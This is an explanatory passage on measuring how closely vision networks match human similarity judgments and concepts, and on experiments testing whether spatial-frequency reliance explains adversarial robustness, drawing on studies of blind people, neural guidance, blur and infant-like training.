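In the odd-one-out task, an observer sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two, which groups the other two together. Observers don't have to rate similarity on a numerical scale, such as choosing between a 6 and a 7 for a cat and a lynx. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) defines the similarity of two objects as the probability that an observer groups them together, averaged over many third objects.

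A network that only outputs labels can't answer the question directly, so the experimenter computes an answer from its representation. Suppose a toy network describes each picture with three numbers, for how strongly it responds to the form of an animal, the form of a cushion and a tabby pattern:

| Picture | Animal form | Cushion form | Tabby pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 3 | 1 | 4 |
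| Hairless sphynx cat | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Cushion with a tabby print | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Plain cushion | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The similarity of two pictures is the dot product of their rows, found by multiplying the two numbers in each column and adding the results. For the tabby and the sphynx, this is 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 16. It is 22 for the tabby and the printed cushion, and 8 for the sphynx and the cushion. The tabby and the cushion are the most similar pair, so the network's odd one out is the sphynx, whereas most people would presumably pick the cushion.

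Mahner and colleagues did the same with the 4,096 numbers in the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, a classifier from 2014. With a dot product, a picture that produces large numbers tends to score as similar to every other picture, so some researchers first scale all the rows to the same length. The toy network picks the sphynx either way, but a real network's choice may depend on the measure, so anyone reporting a result should name the one they used.

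Guessing gives the right answer a third of the time. The upper limit is well below 100 percent because people disagree with one another. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) puts this limit at 66.67 percent for the largest set of human judgments. A model that scores 50 percent is therefore halfway between chance and the upper limit.

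A model can score above some human "ceilings", as it can with error consistency. For a newer dataset, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured human agreement by leaving out one person at a time and checking whether that person's answer matched the majority of the others. If four of five people pick the cushion, those four each match the majority of the others and the fifth does not, so human agreement is 80 percent. A model that picks the cushion scores 100 percent, because it is compared with the majority answer.

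### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares all the relations in a set of objects at once. The experimenter lists how similar people judge each pair to be, makes the same list for the network, and correlates the two lists. The table shows the six pairs formed by four objects. The human column uses invented numbers for the share of trials in which people kept the pair together, and the network column comes from the toy representation.

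| Pair | People | Network | Rank (people) | Rank (network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby, sphynx | 0.85 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Printed cushion, plain cushion | 0.70 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Tabby, printed cushion | 0.25 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| Sphynx, printed cushion | 0.10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Tabby, plain cushion | 0.07 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Sphynx, plain cushion | 0.03 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The two columns use different scales, so researchers often correlate the ranks. If *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks and *n* is the number of pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is

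$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(1+1+4)}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.83$$

This correlation is high even though the network puts a tabby closer to a cushion than to another cat, because the network gets the unrelated pairs right and they make up half the list. In a large collection, nearly all pairs are unrelated, so a good overall correlation can hide the kind of error that matters for a concept. It helps to report odd-one-out accuracy as well, particularly on triples chosen to be difficult.

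The pairs are also not independent, since each object appears in several of them. A significance test should therefore shuffle the objects' names rather than the pairs.

### THINGS, Levels and NIGHTS

THINGS is a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, from animals to tools, with 4.7 million human odd-one-out judgments. The objects form about 1.06 billion possible triples, so the judgments cover less than half a percent of them. Researchers use a statistical model of the answers to estimate the rest. Because the three objects in a trial are usually unrelated, THINGS mostly measures coarse categorical similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass.

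In NIGHTS, by contrast, each trial shows a picture and two variations of it made by an image generator, and people choose the variation that looks more like the original. All three usually show the same kind of thing, so the answer depends on fine visual similarity, for example in pose, layout or colour.

Muttenthaler and colleagues built Levels to cover several degrees of similarity with one task. They collected odd-one-out judgments from 473 people on three types of triple. The table compares agreement among people with the range of scores for networks not trained on similarity judgments.

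| Type of triple | People (%) | Networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 61.9 | 36.1–57.4 |
| Three pictures from one category | 65.9 | 46.0–62.9 |
| Two pictures from one category, one from another | 89.2 | 70.4–93.7 |

ViT-B, a transformer trained on category labels, has the lowest score in the top row, barely above the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. Yet such classifiers did about as well as people when two of the three pictures shared a category. They had learned which pictures belong under the same label, but little about how the labels relate. Their training does little to teach this, since it penalizes calling a lizard a fern as much as calling it a snake.

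Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a case of this in ViT-B, which represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits that share their texture, colour or background. This is fairly direct evidence that visual features can shape a network's concepts, because visual resemblance seems to have determined how ViT-B related lizards to these plants and fruits. This need not have harmed the network's ability to label lizards.

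Two vision-language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision networks on Levels. Training on huge amounts of text had therefore not made these 2025 models answer like people when judging pictures.

### Which dimensions people and a network share

A correlation measures how much two observers agree but not what they agree about. To find that out, Mahner and colleagues computed VGG-16's choices on 20 million triples, as if it were another participant, then fitted the same kind of model to its choices and to people's. This model gives each object a weight on a limited number of dimensions, and the fitting adjusts the weights to predict which object the observer will reject. No weight can be negative, so one dimension can't cancel another, and a large weight means the dimension matters for that object.

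The procedure found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. Two raters, who didn't know whether a dimension came from people or VGG-16, looked at its highest-scoring pictures and judged whether it was mainly visual (round, green, stringy), semantic (to do with food or technology) or a mixture. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people. VGG-16 had a much larger share of visual and mixed dimensions, as did four other networks. This visual bias was smaller in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

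Overall, the similarities derived from people and from VGG-16 correlated at 0.55, so each accounts for about 30 percent of the variance in the other. A few pairs of dimensions matched closely, with correlations up to 0.80, but even these could differ in what they covered. People's animal dimension included animals to which the network's counterpart gave very low weights. The network's dimension also responded strongly to cages, mesh and natural objects that aren't animals, although its top-scoring pictures alone would suggest that it simply detected animals.

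Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time to see which contributed most to each choice. In a sizeable fraction of triples, people and the network picked the same odd one out, but different dimensions contributed most to their choices. Agreement on the odd one out, like agreement on a label, is therefore not enough to establish a shared concept.

In this comparison, people give considered answers and can use anything they know about the objects. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the human visual system may rely mostly on visual properties when it recognizes an object at a glance. If so, the network's visual bias could be fairly close to human recognition, and the network would lack the knowledge that people add afterwards.

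### Context and individual differences

Similarity judgments also depend on what else is shown. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignored context picked the dog as the odd one out and grouped the two vehicles. With a picture of a deer as context, people chose the canoe, since the other two pictures contain animals.

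Born and colleagues' model uses the context picture to change how much each direction in the representation counts. In the toy network, if a picture of a dog tripled the weight of animal form, the tabby's similarity to the sphynx would rise from 16 to 40, but its similarity to the printed cushion would rise only from 22 to 28. The network would then reject the cushion, as people do, even though its representation of each picture had not changed. An answer that differs from people's may therefore come from the weighting, and a reweighted network could pass the test without learning anything new about cats.

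Modelling context improved accuracy by up to 15 percent. Part of this gain may come from how Born and colleagues derived the human answers. In the original experiment, people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues formed each triple from those two and one that the person didn't choose, which they counted as the odd one out. People chose by comparing pictures with the central one, so a model without access to it lacks information that their answers depended on.

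People also differ from one another in how they judge similarity. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, used data from eight people who had arranged the same 100 photographs in a circle, with similar ones close together. DreamSim, a general model of human similarity judgments, correlated with each person's arrangement at 0.245 on average. Chong and colleagues then reweighted its features to fit each person's arrangement of some of the photographs, which raised the correlation for that person's remaining photographs to 0.314. The reweighted models also reproduced which people made similar judgments, so the gain doesn't just reflect a better fit to the arranging task. As with contrast sensitivity, it helps to compare a model with individuals as well as with the average person.

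### Do people who see differently have different concepts?

The third step in the argument from sensitivity to intent assumes that relying on different features produces different concepts. Comparing people whose sight differs can test this assumption. Older adults see fine stripes less well than young adults, but most formed their concepts of everyday objects while their sight was good. People born blind are a much stronger test because they learned what a cat is without any visual detail.

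In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 congenitally blind and 20 sighted adults the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or print. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each property, the researchers recorded how often each group put any two animals in the same pile and correlated the two groups' results. They also compared individuals with the sighted group.

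| Property | Blind group with sighted group | Sighted individuals with sighted group | Blind individuals with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Blind and sighted people agreed closely about animals' shape and texture, though averaging hides some of the variation among blind people. They agreed least about colour, even though sighted people found it the easiest property to put into words, so blind people had evidently not learned what animals look like mainly by memorizing descriptions.

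Blind people's mistakes suggest that they inferred what covers an animal's body from the kind of animal it is. About half said that hippos have fur, a reasonable guess about a mammal, and 55 percent said that sharks have scales. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, and three-quarters of sighted people said that sharks have skin. Kim and colleagues also asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape. Most sighted people chose the parrot, which has neither long legs nor a long neck. Most blind people chose the giraffe, keeping the two birds together. They knew less about the animals' outlines but still distinguished birds from mammals.

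The same pattern appears in a milder form when people judge meaning rather than appearance. Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2024), in *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, had blind and sighted adults rate how similar pairs of words were. The two groups' ratings correlated in every category, at about 0.93 for verbs such as "to bite", 0.69 for mammals and 0.61 for birds. Blind people also agreed less with one another about birds than sighted people did, so they seem to have less settled knowledge of how a crow differs from a seagull, rather than a shared alternative concept of birds. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* likewise reports that blind and sighted people share substantial knowledge of objects and differ in fine details, most of all for animals.

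People can also know about a property without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them. A test of whether blind people know that bananas are yellow would have missed this, just as a test of whether a model's representation contains a feature would miss whether the model uses it.

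### Colour without colour vision

Colour is the hardest case for the view that concepts can survive a loss of sensory input, because only sight provides it. Yet *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research on abstract concepts, notes that many blind people can tell that red is closer to orange than to green. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) summarizes an experiment in which people born blind understood, as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and why. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, adds that the blind participants could make similar inferences about objects they had never heard of.

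Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind and sighted people how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. A fairy-tale book should have many, because colour attracts children, whereas an instruction manual needs few. Blind individuals' estimates correlated with the sighted average at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for sighted individuals. For a version of GPT-4 trained only on text, the correlation was 0.50.

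Red-green dichromats lack one of the three types of cone, and this sensory difference does change how they use colour concepts. Researchers need three dimensions to summarize how people with ordinary colour vision apply the 11 basic colour words: red to green, yellow to blue, and light to dark. *"Red-Green" or "Brown-Green" Dichromats?* finds that two are enough for dichromats, blue to orange and white to black. They confuse samples that other people name differently. But *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that colour-blind people link colours to emotions much as other people do, whether they see patches of colour or read colour words.

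A person's sensitivity can therefore limit how they apply a word to a new sample while leaving the word's relations to other ideas almost unchanged. Concept alignment covers both the word's application and its relations, but they matter for different purposes. For example, a dichromat can discuss what red means on a road sign but may still pick the wrong wire when choosing by color.

These findings show that the third step isn't valid in general, but not that it fails for networks, which may lack the ways people have to make up for missing detail. A blind person can touch a cat, hear it, talk about it and reason about what kind of thing it is. An image classifier learns only from pixels and labels, so if it has learned to recognize cats by their fur, nothing else in its training corrects that. A vision-language model also learns from text, and GPT-4's estimates suggest that text carries a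 lot of information about appearance. I therefore expect a difference in visual features to indicate a different concept more often in a classifier than in a vision-language model.

The tests also differ, because researchers question blind people in words and usually test networks with pictures. A vision-language model's text output might rate a lynx as more like a cat than a cushion, while its image encoder places a photograph of the lynx closer to the cushion. Running the same triples as both words and pictures would distinguish the information the model has about lynxes from what it can extract from an image.

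### Does human-like similarity make a model's features understandable?

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* approaches the third step from the model's side, by examining whether people can understand the features a network uses. It covers six vision transformers: ViT-S and ViT-B, which were trained on labels, plus DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. The researchers extracted features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express a layer's response as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing.

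People saw nine photographs that strongly activated a model's feature, heat maps of where it was active, and a synthetic picture made to activate it. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or wrote a short description of the feature. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On a scale where random clicking scores about 50, people scored 86 for ViT-B's features and 71 for DINOv2's. Each of the four newer models scored below ViT-B on the clicks and on two measures of the descriptions, although people felt most confident with DINOv2's features.

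The researchers compared these scores with how closely each model matched human similarity judgments. Models that agreed better with people on THINGS had features that people understood better, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.85. For fine similarity, measured with NIGHTS and the single-category triples from Levels, the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.26 and none was significant. A model's agreement with people about small visual differences didn't predict how well people understood its features. This fits the evidence from blind people, whose broad categories also seem largely independent of visual detail, and Cai and colleagues' finding that low-level scores don't track how well a model does at its ordinary tasks.

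Six models are very few for such a conclusion. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.85 among six models runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. The study reports 18 correlations between understandability and some form of human alignment. Only the three from THINGS have p-values below 0.05, and none would remain significant after correcting for 18 tests. The three results also aren't independent, since models whose features people could locate tended to have features people could describe.

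Features active in a small region of the image were easier to understand. This property predicted understandability at least about as well, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. Models with such features may also happen to agree with people on THINGS, and the researchers note that six models are too few to separate the two effects.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* also reports a positive but non-significant correlation of 0.71 between the click scores and the models' scores on the coarse triples from Levels. This is hard to reconcile with Muttenthaler and colleagues' results, in which ViT-B had the lowest coarse score and DINOv2 the highest, because people's clicks were most accurate for ViT-B and least accurate for DINOv2. If ViT-B and DINOv2 had again scored lowest and highest on the coarse triples, the correlation would have been negative whatever CLIP and DINOv3 scored. The two studies may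 have used differently trained networks with the same name, or taken representations from different layers. Until the cause is known, anyone who says that one model is closer to human concepts than another should specify the exact network, the layer and the measure of similarity.

Even a firm correlation would be only indirect evidence about concepts. For example, people could perfectly understand a feature such as "snow in the background" even though the network uses it to identify wolves. *Testing whether human-aligned models generalize as intended* covers the more direct approach of retraining one network on human similarity judgments and checking what else changes.

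An easier experiment would be to blur all the THINGS photographs and recompute a network's odd-one-out answers. If its answers about broad categories stayed the same, as a short-sighted person's would without glasses, those categories couldn't depend on fine detail. If the network started grouping cats with cushions, either the categories depend on that detail or the network performs poorly on blurred pictures in general. Repeating the test with a copy of the network trained on blurred pictures would help distinguish between these explanations.

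## Testing whether a frequency mismatch causes other differences

Blurring a trained network's input shows how well it performs without fine detail, but not whether it would have become more like people if it had learned to rely on different frequencies. Researchers test this by training networks to rely on different frequencies and checking what else changes. Most have looked at adversarial robustness, and some at shape bias or similarity to brain activity.

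### Why correlations can't settle it

Robust networks tend to rely on lower spatial frequencies than ordinary ones do. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) reports that units in robust networks prefer lower frequencies, which makes them more like neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaque monkeys. This preference could cause the robustness, since changes to fine detail should have little effect on a network that ignores it. The robustness could also cause the preference, because training against attacks may make a network ignore detail that an attacker can easily change. Or some third change could have produced both.

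*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) shows how a correlation can mislead. Across 30 networks, accuracy under weak attacks correlated at 0.85 with how well the networks predicted the responses of macaque V1 neurons. Dapello and colleagues then built networks whose first stage imitated V1, with and without simulated nerve-cell noise. The two versions predicted V1 responses about equally well, but the one with noise was 31 percentage points more accurate under attack, a difference that nobody could have predicted from the correlation.

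An experimenter therefore has to change the frequency preference directly and then check that it changed, because a network may learn to compensate for altered training pictures. The comparison networks need the same design, the same amount of training, and pictures altered to the same degree in some other way. Otherwise, any benefit might come from training on altered pictures of any kind. Each version also needs several training runs from different random starting points, since two networks trained in the same way still differ a little. The measure of robustness should be separate from the check on frequencies, so that a flaw in one measurement can't produce the expected result in both.

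### Guiding networks with brain activity

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) come closest to meeting these conditions in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They began with networks from *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024). In neural guidance, a network learns to name objects while also learning to match the activity of one region of the human visual cortex. A separate model, fitted to brain scans of people looking at a large collection of photographs, predicts that activity for each training picture.

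Each network was a ResNet-18, a small convolutional design, guided by responses from one of seven brain regions. These ran from V1, where the cortex first processes an image, to the temporal-occipital area (TO), which is important for recognizing objects. Guidance from later regions made networks more robust to adversarial perturbations. Guidance from random noise or from brain responses to the wrong pictures did not, so the benefit depended on pairing each picture with its own response.

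Shao and colleagues then estimated which frequencies each network relied on. They computed adversarial perturbations, kept those that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and measured the share of the perturbations' power in each octave. The table shows how changes in this share correlated with gains in robustness across ten networks (seven guided, three control).

| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness gain |
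|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

Noise disrupts people's object recognition most in the band from 28 to 56 cycles. Ranking the ten networks by their reliance on this band gives almost the same order as ranking them by robustness. The rank correlation is 0.98, which corresponds to two swaps of neighbours. This correlation alone does not show that the networks became robust by adopting the human band.

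However, these correlations are not independent. Reliance is a share of the total power, so more power in one band means less in the others. The guided networks also differed in whatever else they had learned from the brain data.

### Scrambling phase outside a band

To test the human band directly, Shao and colleagues trained new networks without any brain data and used phase scrambling to push them toward chosen frequencies. A grating's phase is its starting position. Phase scrambling moves the gratings that make up a picture to random positions but keeps each one's contrast. An edge appears only where many gratings line up, so scrambling turns outlines into cloudy noise. Scrambling only the frequencies outside a band preserves the structure within it.

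For each frequency, a mask *M* between 0 and 1 sets how much of the original phase φ remains and how much of a random phase φᵣ replaces it:

$$\varphi' = \text{angle}\left(M e^{i\varphi} + (1-M)\,e^{i\varphi_r}\right)$$

The phase is unchanged where *M* is 1 and random where *M* is 0. For example, if *M* is 0.8, an original phase of 0° and a random phase of 90° give a new phase of about 14°.

Scrambling the other frequencies keeps them in the picture but makes them useless for recognition. Filtering is simpler, but it only removes those frequencies, so the network can still use them when it sees an intact picture. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with filters, the networks' reliance on the human band barely rose, and none of them became more robust.

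The main experiment used ResNet-18s trained on 50 ImageNet categories, with either 30 or 50 percent of the training pictures replaced by scrambled ones. Each version had five networks, which were tested on unscrambled pictures under attacks that could change each pixel by 1 to 7 of 255 brightness levels. Every condition replaced the same share of pictures, so the conditions also serve as controls for one another.

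| Structure left intact in the scrambled pictures | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 28–56 cycles per image (human band) | Lower, especially with more scrambled pictures |
| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Frequencies that a blur would keep | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human band in half, below 3.5 cycles in half | Lower |
| All except the human band | Lower |
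| All except below 3.5 cycles | Lower still |

Shao and colleagues repeated the perturbation analysis and confirmed that training toward the human band made the networks rely more on it, as intended, but it also made them less robust. Guided networks had relied more on both the human band and low frequencies, so the combined condition tested whether the human band helps only alongside low frequencies, and found that the combination didn't help either.

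The last two rows of the table test whether networks need each band. Scrambling the human band did some harm, but less than scrambling the lowest frequencies. Even that harm may overstate the band's importance, because a network that loses the band can shift to higher frequencies, where attacks are easier.

A low-frequency preference produced a modest gain in robustness, but too little to explain the effect of neural guidance. For a fair comparison, Shao and colleagues trained a few more low-frequency networks from pretrained settings, as they had the guided networks. These shifted two to four times as far toward low frequencies as the guided networks had. One type was no more robust than any guided network. The other only matched the network guided by the lateral occipital region, and that network had barely shifted toward low frequencies.

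The new networks' representations also remained unlike the brain's. Shao and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare the networks' responses to 1,000 photographs with brain activity in V1, V4 (an intermediate region) and TO. Most of the new networks were no more similar to the brain than ordinary networks. One version with a strong low-frequency preference was slightly more similar to V1 and V4, but still much less similar than the guided networks, and none had a clear advantage in TO. The brain data came from a single participant, so the exact similarities could differ for other people.

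### What the scrambling experiment leaves open

The experiment used one small convolutional design and 50 categories, so a vision transformer or a network trained on far more pictures could respond differently.

A greater concern is that Shao and colleagues used adversarial attacks to measure both reliance and robustness. They got very similar frequency profiles with other types and strengths of attack, so the profiles don't depend on one attack algorithm. But noise, filtering and attacks can each give a different band for the same network. Subramanian and colleagues found the human band with noise masking, which Shao and colleagues did not use on their networks.

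The experiment also changed how much the networks relied on the human band, but it did not show whether their recognition channels narrowed. An ordinary ResNet-50's channel differs from people's mainly in width rather than centre, and a network could rely more on the 28–56 band while remaining just as sensitive to noise everywhere else. Narrow channels may therefore still make networks robust, although adversarial training widens the channel, which is evidence against this. Running the masking test on the scrambling-trained networks would show whether their channels had narrowed.

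Anyone repeating the work should also check the mask for the human band. The published formula centres it at 4.5 octaves. Subramanian and colleagues counted those octaves from 1.75 cycles per image, which puts the centre at 39.6 cycles per image, but the formula as written counts from 1, which would put it at 22.6. The increased reliance on the intended band suggests that only the notation is wrong, and the public code should show whether that is right.

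### Low frequencies and a simulated visual cortex

*Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) attributes a larger role in robustness to low frequencies. The study used networks guided by V1 activity from mice or monkeys. Mouse guidance raised the average size of the smallest perturbation that fooled a network from 1.34 to 3.09 brightness levels. Monkey guidance raised it from 1.93 to 2.64 in a different network trained on different pictures.

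Li and colleagues used hybrid images, which combine the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another, to show that both kinds of guidance shifted networks toward low frequencies. The shift was larger with mouse guidance, probably because mice see much less detail than monkeys. For the pictures used in the two experiments, a typical V1 neuron prefers about 2.7 cycles per image in mice and 16.3 in monkeys.

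They then placed a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18 and trained it on CIFAR-10. The network became more robust to attacks and to everyday damage such as noise. Too much blur reduced accuracy on damaged pictures. The link between low frequencies and robustness was weaker on ImageNet's larger pictures.

Unlike phase scrambling, this blur stays in place during an attack. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, and Li and colleagues' blur (σ = 1.5 pixels) halves the amplitude of a grating with 4 cycles per image and leaves only 6 percent at 8 cycles. An attacker therefore has to use coarse changes, whatever the rest of the network has learned. Shao and colleagues' networks had no such protection at test time. Shao and colleagues took the 1.5-pixel setting from Li and colleagues for one of their masks, but in a picture 224 pixels wide it halves the amplitude at 28 cycles per image. Their mask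 therefore kept much finer detail and wasn't a close replication.

Another result supports Shao and colleagues' view that a learned preference for low frequencies isn't enough to make a network robust. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compares two networks that both rely on low frequencies. The adversarially trained one was robust, but the one that had only learned to use low frequencies had no resistance to a standard attack.

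The V1-like first stage that Dapello and colleagues built consists of fixed filters tuned to stripes of various widths and orientations. Two kinds of simulated cell process the filters' output: simple cells, which respond to stripes in a particular position, and complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. The stage then adds noise that grows with each cell's response. A ResNet-50 with this front end was 51.1 percent correct under attack, compared with 16.4 percent for an ordinary one, and lost about four points on unaltered pictures. Dapello and colleagues then removed one part at a time and retrained the network:

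| Part removed | Change in accuracy under attack (points) |
|---|---|
| Noise | −30.6 |
| Complex cells | −4.5 |
| High-frequency filters | −3.8 |
| Simple cells | −2.0 |
| Low-frequency filters | −1.6 |

Removing the high-frequency filters made the model less robust to attacks, though slightly more robust to everyday image damage. If a low-frequency preference had caused the robustness to attacks, removing those filters should have increased it. The noise was by far the most important part, but it worked best with the filters. Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of the full improvement. More than half of the improvement remained when Dapello and colleagues switched off the noise during the attack, so training with noise must have changed what the later layers learned.

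These accuracies are averages over three kinds of attack. One kind could change each pixel by at most one brightness level, and the other two limited only the total change to the picture. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) tested the V1-like stage on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to eight levels per pixel, a common standard. Accuracy was 9.5 percent, compared with 31.5 percent after adversarial training. A front end made from standard mathematical filters and plain noise, without any brain data, reached 24.8 percent.

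Biological detail may matter more for robustness to everyday image damage. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reports that this robustness fell by a relative 8.7 percent when the filters no longer followed the distributions found in V1.

### Training on blurred pictures

In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight convolutional network designs on a mixture of clear and blurred pictures. In the strong-blur version, a fifth of the pictures stayed clear and the rest were blurred with a σ of 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels. Jang and Tong then showed the networks gratings and confirmed that the units had come to prefer lower frequencies. In most networks, the units also responded to a wider range of frequencies, so blur training doesn't seem to produce a narrow, human-like channel.

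The strong-blur networks chose shape over texture more than 60 percent of the time, much more often than ordinary networks but less often than people. Blur training improved accuracy on 14 of 19 kinds of damage, including several kinds of noise, but strong blur did not help with fog, snow or reduced contrast. The networks were also better at predicting activity in early visual areas. Their errors became slightly more like people's, though Wolff and colleagues achieved a larger gain by blurring pictures only at test time. Three vision transformers showed similar trends in shape bias, robustness to damage and similarity to human brain scans.

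Jang and Tong also found a small gain in adversarial robustness. Accuracy on images with adversarial changes of up to 0.001 per pixel rose from 13.6 to 19.6 percent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is only about a quarter of one brightness level.

*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023) found that training on a mix of blurred and sharp images helped networks recognize objects from a broader range of frequencies, but barely improved their recognition of global shape.

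### Imitating infant vision

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) altered training pictures to imitate how vision develops from birth to age 25. The pictures were blurred and nearly colourless early in training and gradually became sharper and more colourful. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, they took each picture's Fourier transform and removed every component weaker than a threshold, which fell as the simulated age increased. They tested the networks on unaltered pictures.

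In a ResNet-50, the full sequence raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.85. Lu and colleagues then trained networks with only some of the changes:

| Aspects of development included | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast sensitivity accounted for most of the effect and was the main source of robustness to both everyday image damage and adversarial attacks. The table has only one training run per row, so the small difference between 0.41 and 0.44 may be due to chance, but the jump to 0.73 is probably too large for that.

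Lu and colleagues suggest that the strong components of a picture carry its overall structure, while the weak ones mostly add texture. Fine detail is usually weaker than coarse structure, so removing weak components probably acts partly as a low-pass filter. Unlike a blur, however, it can preserve fine detail that is strong, such as a crisp outline. A network trained this way could learn to use sharp outlines and ignore faint surface texture, which simple frequency bands can't describe.

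The comparison may still underestimate the effect of blur. Sharpness matures faster than contrast sensitivity, so the networks spent less of their training on blurred pictures than on low-contrast ones. *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* (2021) describes a network that started with blurred pictures and moved gradually to sharp ones. On the most blurred test pictures, it did no better than a network trained only on sharp ones. A network that saw both kinds throughout training did better than people. Jang and Tong also blurred pictures throughout training and got a shape bias above 0.6. A fairer comparison would simulate each kind of immaturity for the same length of time.

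When Lu and colleagues used the same levels of sharpness, contrast and colour in random order, the network chose shape less often. The benefit therefore came partly from the order, not only from the variety of altered pictures.

High shape bias on cue-conflict pictures can overstate how well a network recognizes shape, so Lu and colleagues also tested networks on shapes hidden in the layout of a scene, such as a cat formed by the buildings of a village. Their most shape-biased network identified 36 percent of the shapes, compared with 9 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 14 percent for one trained on pictures with altered textures. The infant sequence therefore seems to have improved recognition of global form as well as reducing reliance on texture.

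Lu and colleagues' results are good evidence that the training sequence changes shape bias and robustness. They are much weaker evidence that it does so through a frequency preference, because the study did not measure which frequencies the networks relied on. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) also reports greater robustness to everyday damage, in networks that learned from videos without labels. Its sequence covered colour, sharpness and smooth motion, and each helped by itself, so networks can benefit from an infant-like start without the contrast step.

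### How the results fit together

Much of the apparent conflict with Shao and colleagues comes from differences in the size of the attacks. The table gives the largest change allowed per pixel, out of 255 brightness levels, assuming that pixel values in these studies run from 0 to 1. The accuracies from Dapello and colleagues are averages over three kinds of attack, and this limit applies to only one of them.

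| Intervention | Largest pixel change | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blur training (Jang and Tong) | 0.26 | 13.6 → 19.6 |
| Infant sequence (Lu and colleagues) | 0.26 | 11 → 39 |
| V1-like first stage (Dapello and colleagues) | 1 (one of three kinds of attack) | 16.4 → 51.1 (average of all three) |
| V1-like first stage (Su and Kempe) | 8 | 0 → 9.5 |
| Low-frequency scrambling (Shao and colleagues) | 7 | Little or no gain |

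The weakest attack Shao and colleagues used allowed changes about four times as large as those allowed by the strongest comparable attack on the blur-trained or infant-trained networks. A low-frequency preference could protect a network from very faint perturbations but fail against somewhat larger ones. Testing all of these networks with the same perturbation sizes, from a quarter of a level to eight levels, would show whether the infant sequence has any effect that low-frequency scrambling doesn't.

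The studies also measured different outcomes. Much of the energy in random noise is at high frequencies, so a network that ignores fine detail should tolerate it better. Li and colleagues found that neural guidance helped most against this kind of noise. The texture in cue-conflict pictures is also partly fine detail, so a network that ignores it can rely more on shape. A frequency preference could plausibly explain both results. However, an attacker can move the perturbation to whatever frequencies the network still uses.

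Photographs have much more contrast at low frequencies, and Li and colleagues argue that an attacker therefore has to make larger changes there to push a picture into another category. A component's amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so one at 40 cycles per image has about a sixteenth of the amplitude of one at 2.5, and the same small change would disturb the finer component far more. This may be why low frequencies help a little and the human band doesn't. It doesn't fully explain the combined condition, in which networks also learned to use the lowest frequencies and still became less robust.

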